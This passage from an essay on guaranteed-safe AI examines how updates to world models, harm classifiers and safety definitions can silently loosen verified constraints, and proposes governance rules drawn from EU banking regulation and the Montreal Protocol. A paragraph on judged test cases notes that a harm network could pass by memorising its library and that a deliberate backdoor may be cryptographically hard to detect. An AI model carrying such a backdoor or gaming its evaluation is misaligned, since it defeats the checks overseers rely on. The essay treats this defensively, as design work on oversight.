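Fulton and Platzer write that such an update "preserves the original model's safety properties". But their formal definition requires only that the new script prove the new formula, and it doesn't require the new *safe* to have any relation to the old one. An update that replaced "the tank never overflows" with "the water level is a number" would satisfy the definition. The updates they describe are stricter. One learns equations from data, takes the desired safety constraint as an input, and proves that constraint for the learned equations.

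A stricter definition could also require proofs that the old *init* implies the new one and that the new *safe* implies the old one. The updated formula would then cover at least the old starting states and guarantee at least as much. The *plant* could still change, and many of the paper's updates change it. One update replaces an unknown parameter with a measured value, and another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations. Both typically give the controller more freedom. A third adds noise to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to account for it.

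Fulton and Platzer use these updates to prepare for several possible environments:

1. Before deployment, engineers generate a finite set of *feasible models*. Each one comes with a safety proof and two monitors, which check whether the model allows a proposed action and whether an observed result fits its predictions.
2. While the system runs, it takes only actions that every feasible model allows.
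3. After each action, it discards the models that conflict with the result.
4. With fewer models left, more actions become available. An active version of the method favours safe actions whose results will help to eliminate models.

For instance, a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second and commands braking of 4 m/s². Its brakes might deliver 50%, 80% or 100% of that. It must initially allow for the weakest brakes, which need 100 metres to bring the closing speed to zero. If it then measures a deceleration of 3.2 m/s², only the 80% model remains, and the car may wait until the gap is 62.5 metres.

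This procedure deliberately loosens the constraint by removing models from a worst-case class. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system is still safe if one of the initial models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so the system never discards it, and every action must be safe under it.

The proof depends on that assumption. If every model is wrong, the observations may eliminate them all. In the published algorithm, an action is available if all remaining models allow it, so every action is available when no models remain. The car could then do anything when it has the least reliable information about its surroundings. A practical version needs a fallback for this case.

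In the main experiment, simulated cars with adaptive cruise control had an unknown error in their acceleration that could differ between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method never violated the safety constraint. It had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer and earned more reward. In another experiment, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The system restored the full set of models between the two tasks, which tightened the constraint again.

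These results support the theorem, but the experiments gave the system a set of models that included the true one, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs don't cover the code they tested.

### Proving the relation in the right direction

A recent method closes the gap in the formal definition. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use a logic in which people can state and prove that one system refines another. They write α ≤ β if every state that α can reach is also one that β can reach from the same start. The rule for transferring a safety proof is

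α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

If φ always holds after running β, it also always holds after running α. The property φ is the same in both cases, so moving from β to α cannot weaken it.

Engineers still have to check refinement in the right direction. Suppose the old model of a tank allows a net flow between −1 and 1 litres per second, and a new model allows only −0.5 to 0.5. The new model refines the old one, so the old proof carries over and the current controller still passes. But the new model also excludes flows that some other controllers can't handle, so those controllers may now pass too.

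To rule out a loosening, engineers have to prove the reverse, that the new model of the world allows everything the old one did. Prebet and Platzer show that a refinement of one part of a program carries over to the whole program around it. For any controller *c* written in their language, it follows that if plant_old ≤ plant_new, then

[{*c*; plant_new}*] safe → [{*c*; plant_old}*] safe.

If the new model allows every behavior the old one allows, any controller that is safe under the new model is also safe under the old one. A short proof about the physics, such as that every flow between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2, therefore covers all controllers. The method considers what can happen, not how likely it is, so it would be better suited to a rule that a tank must never overflow than to a limit on the yearly probability of harm.

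Prebet and Platzer also show why additions that look harmless need a proof. Suppose someone adds an instruction that checks whether a new variable *x* is 0 and then sets it to 1. Nothing else in the program uses *x*. If the instruction is inside a loop, the check fails on the second pass and the run stops. A verifier could then certify a controller that would have caused an accident on the third pass. Prebet and Platzer's rules for new variables permit a plain assignment to *x*, which never stops a run.

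When engineers fit a model to measurements, the effect of new data on the guarantee depends on whether the system itself has changed. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two cases. If the system is unchanged, new data can only enlarge the set of behaviours the model predicts, which can't loosen a worst-case constraint. If the system has changed, the new set may leave out old behaviours, and no statistical guarantee is available until there are enough new measurements. The engineer sets a parameter for how far to trust the old data. Somebody who replaces one pump and declares the water works a changed system could therefore discard years of records that would have kept the constraint strict.

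Few researchers have tested such updates in full. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update", and found little direct evidence on automatically re-certifying world models that change continuously. According to the survey, a new dynamics model can invalidate the safety margins built around the old one, and a changed cost function can invalidate the ranking of plans.

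### Judged cases for learned predicates

These proofs are hard to apply when a neural network decides what counts as harm, because there is no written definition to analyze. For a small network, a verifier might be able to prove that the new version flags every input the old one flagged. Requiring this proof would rule out a loosening, but it would also stop engineers from correcting false alarms. A more practical test is to check that every new version classifies a fixed set of human-judged cases as before.

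The library at the water works might contain 300 simulated episodes that a panel of doctors judged harmful, along with others it judged harmless. A version may loosen the limit if it misses a harmful episode. Flagging a harmless one makes the limit stricter, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Cases close to the boundary are the most useful. If somebody raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, a harmful episode that the old network scored at 0.55 will expose the change, but a mass poisoning scored at 0.99 will not. The library should also include episodes from controllers that failed verification, because a loosening would let those controllers pass. Engineers should also describe each case in ordinary words, since the old files may not work with a new model that has different states.

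If the 300 harmful cases are a random sample and a network flags them all, engineers can be about 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of episodes like these. The calculation is the same as for years without harm.

But the library can't show whether the network recognises harm in other kinds of episodes, such as those that a search for new controllers finds because the network misses their harm. A network that had memorised the 300 cases and flagged nothing else would also pass. Developers could move towards this by accident if they train the network on the library or keep adjusting it after seeing which cases it gets wrong. Keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly would help, but it would not reliably expose a deliberate backdoor, which Dalrymple and colleagues note can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

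### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Costs | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a newly permitted policy | Both versions in a form the verifier can run | As much computing time as engineers choose to spend | Whether the search missed a policy |
| Contract refinement | Both contracts in the same terms | A proof for each changed component | Whether the assumptions are true |
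| Sound abstraction | A relation between the two sets of states | A proof that covers every state and action | Whether the relation names the states correctly |
| Conservative extension | Formal definitions, with additions only | Little for explicit definitions, but possibly unlimited time for others | How old terms apply to new things |
| Verification-preserving updates | A proof script, and an accurate model in the feasible set | Proofs before deployment and monitors during it | Whether the new safety property is as strong as the old one |
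| Judged cases | Verdicts from people whom others trust | Experts' time, and a regular supply of new cases | Everything outside the library |

Starting with the search makes sense because finding one newly permitted policy rules out a proof. If the search finds nothing, a proof of refinement or sound abstraction can show that the change permits no new policies. For many changes engineers will have neither, and they should then record the result as unknown. Recording it as "equal" would let a loosening through whenever the model was too complicated to analyse.

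## Bringing model and definition changes under the amendment procedure

Once engineers have tested whether a change loosens the constraint, an organisation can use the result to decide who must approve it. At the water works, changing the safety text requires sixty days' notice and a two-thirds majority. The board could extend this procedure to every change that might permit a new policy, whichever file the change is in. The rule below is an untested proposal, but banks and the parties to an environmental treaty use rules that resemble parts of it.

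### A rule based on effect

The rule covers every item on the list of dependencies. Whoever proposes a change compares the permitted sets before and after it, and the result determines the route:

| Result of the comparison | Route |
|---|---|
| Proved equal | Notice to the board |
| Proved smaller | Notice to the board, stating whether the current controller still passes |
| Larger | Full amendment |
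| Neither set contains the other | Full amendment |
| Unknown | Full amendment |

In other words, a change can go ahead on notice only if somebody has proved that

Perm(new) ⊆ Perm(old).

The burden of proof lies with the proposer. An engineer who can't tell whether a change loosens the constraint has to ask the board.

Suppose the engineers want to delete the third model of the pipe network, in which the pipes are corroded, because contractors have relined the old mains. The edit removes a few lines from a parameter file and doesn't change the safety text.

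1. The hash of the full dependency list changes, so the edit counts as a proposal.
2. The engineers search for a newly permitted policy and find one at once, because the deletion lowers the current controller's worst case from 1.4 to 0.6 in 1,000.
3. Removing a model from a worst-case class never forbids a policy, so the new permitted set is larger and the change needs full amendment.
4. The board receives the inspection reports on the mains, the newly permitted controller and both harm rates.
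5. Until the board votes, all three models stay in the class.

The board may well approve, since the loosening is justified if the mains are sound. But the specialists who judge the inspection reports can't decide for consumers whether to accept a risk of 1.4 in 1,000 if the reports are wrong. The board could also attach a condition, such as an hourly chlorine reading at the last houses, which would soon reveal any remaining corrosion.

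Deciding which edits need a vote by which file they change would work badly here. The deletion would go through without a vote if only edits to the safety text needed one. Requiring a vote on every edit to the model would mean that correcting a misspelt comment took sixty days.

Requiring an exact proof also prevents small changes from adding up. If each new permitted set lies inside the one before it, the last lies inside the first, however many changes there were. A rule with a tolerance doesn't guarantee this. If each change could raise the highest permitted risk by 2%, 35 changes could double it.

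The board also has to decide which version counts as "old". Suppose it approved a model that permits doses from 0.5 to 2 milligrams per litre, and the engineers, after giving notice, narrow the range to 1–1.5 because of a scare that turns out to be unfounded. If the rule compares each change with the version in use, returning to the approved range is a loosening and needs a vote. Engineers who foresee this will hesitate to tighten anything. Comparing each change with the version the board last approved by vote solves the problem, because any range within 0.5 to 2 then needs only notice. But engineers could then return to a model they have reason to think is wrong, so the notice should explain why the reason for tightening no longer applies.

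### How the EU classifies changes to banks' models

Many European banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The models produce *risk-weighted exposure amounts*, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one, and a bank must hold capital in proportion to their total. A new model that lowers the total lets the bank hold less capital against the same loans, much as a new world model can let a riskier controller pass verification.

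The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these credit-risk models into three groups:

| Route | Fall in risk-weighted amounts |
|---|---|
| Permission from the supervisor | At least 1.5% of the bank's total, or at least 15% of the amount for the loans the model covers |
| Notice at least two months in advance | At least 5% of the amount for the loans the model covers |
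| Notice afterwards, at least once a year | All other changes |

The annexes list further changes that need permission or advance notice regardless of their size. The percentages apply only to falls, so a change that makes a bank look riskier needs permission or advance notice only if it is on those lists.

For example, suppose a bank's total is €100 billion, of which its mortgage model accounts for €8 billion. A revision that lowers the mortgage figure by 12% removes €0.96 billion, or 0.96% of the total, so the bank has to give two months' notice. A 20% cut would cross both thresholds for permission. Two successive 12% cuts would lower the figure by 22.6%, though neither cut reaches 15%. Banks must not split a material change in this way, and when in doubt they must choose the category of highest potential materiality.

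Trading models have different thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025), a change generally needs permission if it lowers a combined risk measure by at least 10% or raises it by at least 15%, and other changes need four weeks' notice. A model change that halved this measure, as JPMorgan's change halved its value at risk, would need the supervisor's permission. The capital requirements that use this measure apply from 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Own funds requirements for market risk*.

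The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would keep the 1.5%, 15% and 5% thresholds for model changes but shorten the list of changes that always need permission. The authority sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The thresholds in the 2014 regulation apply until the Commission adopts a replacement.

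These rules nearly classify changes by effect, but they measure the effect only on the loans a bank has now. A revision that halves the risk weight of a kind of loan the bank doesn't yet own has no measured effect, even if the bank is about to buy many such loans. A reviewer who reruns the verifier only on the current controller makes the same mistake. The bank rules partly make up for this by listing changes that always need permission. The EBA kept some changes on those lists because the effect of a fundamental change may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle.

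The draft also leaves a gap for changes that affect several models. A bank would test each model against the 1.5% threshold separately. If five models each account for 10% of the bank's total and a new method cuts each model's figure by 12%, each cut is 1.2% of the total, but together they come to 6%. Unless the method is on the list, the bank would need to give notice but not ask for permission. The EBA considered adding the effects together but decided against it, mainly to spare banks work.

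Its measure for a changed definition of default is more useful for safety specifications. The bank counts every loan or borrower whose status changes, in either direction, and divides by the number of defaults before the change. The retrained harm network dropped 7 of its 12 flags and added 2, so its ratio is 9/12, or 75%. This is far more informative than the overall rate of agreement. The weakness is that each bank would set its own threshold.

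### Replacing a model that has become false

An approval procedure can keep a false model in use. A guarantee based on a model that no longer fits the river protects nobody, and waiting sixty days for a vote could make matters worse. The EBA reports that supervisors' approval processes add significantly to the time banks take to put a model change into use, which delays fixes for known deficiencies.

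Under the effect-based rule, only a loosening has to wait. Engineers who discover a new danger can add it to the class on notice, because adding a model to a worst-case class never permits a new policy. They can even put part of a mixed change into effect immediately. In the dosing example, the old model permits doses from 0.5 to 2, and a new one, in which surges are rarer but by-products are more dangerous, permits 0.25 to 1. If the engineers require a dose to pass under both models, only 0.5 to 1 remains. This always works as a tightening, since

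Perm(old) ∩ Perm(new) ⊆ Perm(old).

Doses above 1 are then forbidden at once, and doses below 0.5 have to wait for the vote.

After the board approves a new model, it could keep both models in force for a trial period, because a hurried replacement may also be wrong. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that whoever deploys a system should first establish that its learned environment is valid for the intended use, because an error can spread to every system trained in that environment and every certification based on it. During the trial, a monitor can compare both models' predictions with measurements. Dropping the old model loosens the constraints, so the board should set the date or conditions for dropping it when it votes on the new one.

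Sometimes no policy passes under both models. Suppose new evidence shows that pathogens are four times as harmful as the engineers thought and that by-products are less dangerous. The earlier formula for the harm from a dose *d*, 0.4/*d* + 0.4*d* per 1,000, becomes 1.6/*d* + 0.15*d*. Only doses from about 2.67 to 4 pass under the new model, and all of them fail under the old one.

| Dose | Harm per 1,000, old model | Harm per 1,000, new model |
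|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2.19 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.98 |

The town needs water, so switching everything off is not an option. The board could approve a backup in advance, such as manual dosing combined with advice to boil water. Without an approved backup, the least risky choice for people who don't know which model to trust is a dose of 2.19, which has the smallest worst case. It exceeds the limit by 6% in both models, whereas a dose of 1 would exceed it by 75% if the new model is right.

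Engineers shouldn't give themselves the authority to knowingly exceed the limit. An emergency clause could specify who may exceed it, how they must choose the policy and how many days they have before the board meets. Without an end date, the exception could become the normal way of running the works.

More broadly, critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can model an open domain, such as natural language, conservatively enough to be sound without forbidding everything useful. If they are right, engineers would have to repair their models too often for any board to review the changes. Supporters reply that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, and that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees needs no repair whether the reading is 28 or 31.

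A record of past changes would help settle this for a particular system. If most repairs add dangers that the model had missed, the critics are right about that domain, because the model was never conservative and the earlier guarantees were unreliable whoever approved them. If most repairs remove excess caution, waiting for a vote is expensive or inconvenient but rarely unsafe.

### Fixed and moving references

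A safety text can refer to one dated version of a definition or to whatever version is current. International standards use a similar convention, where a dated reference means only that edition and an undated one means the latest.

Suppose the water works defines harm by the health ministry's list of waterborne illnesses. If the text refers to the list of 1 January 2026, its meaning can't change without a vote, but an illness that doctors recognise in March stays outside the limit until the board acts. If the text refers to the current list, the new illness counts immediately. But the ministry could also remove mild stomach cramps from the list to save clinics paperwork, loosening a limit it may not know exists. Naming a supplier's AI model without its version also creates a reference whose meaning can change without a vote, even if no one intended it.

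A compromise is to refer to "the list of 1 January 2026 and any illness added since". Additions then apply automatically, but removals need a vote. For a list of exceptions, such as emergencies that justify a low dose, only removals would apply automatically. One-way references accumulate outdated entries, so the board would have to review them periodically.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, uses fixed values for a scientific quantity. Countries multiply the tonnes of each substance by its *ozone-depleting potential*, which compares its effect on ozone with that of the refrigerant CFC-11, and the treaty limits the weighted total. The annexes list a value of 1.0 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113. If scientists published a lower estimate for CFC-113, the annex value would stay at 0.8 until the parties changed it.

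Article 2(9) sets out how they can do so:

1. The parties base the decision on regular assessments by expert panels.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they need a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. It must include a majority of the developing countries that operate under Article 5(1) and a majority of the other countries.
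5. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive official notice of it.

If 86 of 90 developing countries and 14 of 30 other countries vote for a proposal, it has 83% of the votes but fails, because 14 is not a majority of 30. A water board could similarly require both a majority of the members who represent consumers and a majority of those who pay for the chlorine.

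A vote makes sense even for a scientific estimate, because changing the estimate changes what countries may produce. Suppose a country's limit is its weighted total in a base year, when it made 100 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-113. The limit is then 100 + 80 = 180. If the parties lowered the value for CFC-113 to 0.4 and recalculated the base year, the limit would be 140. The country could make 350 tonnes of CFC-113 alone, up from 225, but only 140 tonnes of CFC-11 alone, down from 180. Under the effect-based rule, this would be a mixed change.

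The procedure is lighter than an ordinary treaty amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. It also separates two judgements that JPMorgan never brought together, since experts assess the science and the parties decide whether to adopt the result.

### Agreeing on a learning rule in advance

A board can avoid voting on every batch of data by approving the method that turns data into a model. If *L* is the method and *D* is the data so far, the safety text refers to *L*(*D*) instead of a particular model. New data can then loosen or tighten the constraint without a vote, and only changes to *L* or to the sources of *D* need a vote.

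The night-time cut, with its 5% chance of harm in a surge, passes only if the highest surge rate in the class is at most 2% a year. The board could approve this learning rule: every January, engineers pool the records of 15 comparable intakes and include every surge rate up to the 95% upper confidence limit. Suppose none of the 15 has a surge in ten years. That makes 150 years of records, and the upper limit is

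1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 1.98%.

The night-time cut's worst case is then 0.99 in 1,000, so it passes. With one surge in the 150 years, the upper limit would be about 3.1% and the worst case about 1.6 in 1,000, so the night-time cut would fail.

The advantage is that the board can do this calculation before it votes. It then knows what evidence would permit the night-time cut, and can reject the learning rule if 150 years of records seem too few. Engineers who later want to drop an intake where surges are frequent would need a vote, because they would be changing the data sources.

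The fixed date also matters because engineers who could choose when to update would wait for a run of good years. Even with a fixed date, recalculating a 95% limit every year gives it many chances to be too low. A method that stays valid however often people check the data, such as the betting monitor of Kurečka and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

Financial regulators have also had to decide how to treat new data. Under the EBA's draft, re-estimating a model on new data counts as a change to it, even if the method stays the same. Adding the latest year's observations normally requires notice only afterwards, but removing years from the calibration data requires advance notice. The European Commission's rules for trading models go further and exempt routine alignment with data sources, error corrections and minor maintenance, provided that banks stay within the approved methods and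 keep records. Exempting corrections would be risky for a safety specification, because an engineer could describe almost any loosening as correcting an overcautious model.

A learning rule is easy to approve if people can foresee what it will permit. "Retrain the harm network every month on the latest clinic records" is also a learning rule, but no board could tell which policies it would allow in a year. The board could limit the damage by setting an outer boundary on what the rule can permit. For surges, it might require the class to include rates up to at least 1.5%, however clean the records are. The rule could then never permit a policy with more than a 6.7% chance of harming someone in a surge, regardless of the data. For a harm network, the boundary might be a second, fixed network whose check a policy must also pass.

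No learning rule can protect against a wrong assumption built into it. If a changing climate makes storms more frequent, 150 years of records will make surges look rarer than they now are. An expiry date would at least force the board to reconsider the assumption.

### Keeping votes meaningful

If the board has to vote on dozens of technical changes a year, its members may stop reading them. Requests to change models similarly strained bank supervisors' resources, according to the EBA, and left supervisors less able to investigate emerging risks on their own initiative. The EBA therefore proposed requiring permission for fewer changes. Relying on the percentages alone would have ended the requirement for about 70% of the changes that needed permission in the previous three years, which the EBA considered too many.

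Learning rules and one-way references would take much of the routine work off the board's agenda. The board could also vote on several changes together, as long as it sees the effect of each one. The EBA's draft requires banks to break down the effect of a bundle by change. For each loosening, the board would probably learn most from seeing the worst newly permitted policy that engineers can find, along with its risk under the old model. "This change would allow a night-time cut with a risk of 2 in 1,000 under the present model" is much easier to judge than a revised table of surge rates.

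The board might let a committee approve a small loosening if no newly permitted policy had a risk above 1.05 in 1,000 under the model the board last voted on. Because every change would be judged under that model, repeated small changes couldn't add up to a large one. But a search for the riskiest newly permitted policy might miss it, so the committee would need a proved upper bound on these policies' risk.

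Another option is to let a change take effect unless somebody objects. The EU uses this method for some technical rules. In June 2026 the Commission adopted temporary adjustments to the capital rules for trading, and The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that the European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended by three more. This saves time, but silence may mean only that nobody has read the proposal, so the method seems suitable only for small loosenings.

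Research on deliberation could improve the votes that remain. In a 2024 call, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for projects of up to 18 months. It asked for tools for deliberation, ways to reach a bargain when people's preferences are incompatible, and ways to find out a society's *risk curve*, which shows how often people would accept accidents with at least a given number of deaths. This curve could help a board spot a model change that leaves the total risk the same but replaces scattered illnesses with a small chance of mass poisoning.

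The call does not ask these teams to decide who should approve an updated world model. It assigns other teams, with whom they might collaborate, to develop world models and manage their versions. Ammann later described workflows in which people and AI systems update models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more, and asked which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. She did not propose who must consent to an update. The call was written before the teams were chosen, so one of them may have taken up the question since. The tools the call describes would work as well for a vote on a learning rule or an outer boundary as for a vote on the specification.

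### Who classifies the change

The rule gives considerable power to whoever compares the permitted sets. If that person works for the manager who wants the night-time cut, they may mark changes "proved equal" when they are not. Banks classify their own changes, but under the EBA's draft, an independent internal unit has to review the classification. When a bank gives advance notice, its supervisor has two months to reclassify the change as one that needs permission.

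A water works could use any of three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Works well against | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classifier | Pressure from managers | The classifier depends on the works for data, expertise or income |
| Right of challenge | Mistakes that outsiders can recognise | Nobody with the right to object understands the notice |
| Default to full amendment | Changes too complicated to analyse | Somebody falsely reports a proof |

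The default takes the least effort and removes an important incentive for engineers to leave changes unanalysed. But it protects only against uncertainty that someone admits. Requiring a proof that anyone can check by computer makes false reporting much harder. The health regulator could check it without trusting the engineers or knowing much about chlorine.

A proof can't show that "drain" in the new model refers to the actual drain, or that the list of dependencies is complete. Independent experts are most valuable for checking these two things, which are a small part of the work. If two experts each miss one loosening in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. The second expert adds little if both rely on the same faulty plan of the pipes.

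A right of challenge would let any board member send a change to full amendment during the notice period. Residents could have the same right if enough of them signed a request. Some people might object to everything, so the board could ask challengers to name a policy they think the change permits or a group they think it no longer protects. The works should then have to run the comparison for them, since few residents have a verifier. Challengers could also learn whom to approach from the answers to Stanford Law School's questions about who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if it proves inadequate.

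Changing the classification rule, the verifier's settings or the list of people who may object should also require full amendment. Under the EBA's draft, a bank that revises its own policy for classifying model changes would only have to notify its supervisor afterwards. At the water works, the same rule would let an engineer redefine "equal" to mean "equal for the current controller" and then delete the corroded pipes from the model just by giving notice.
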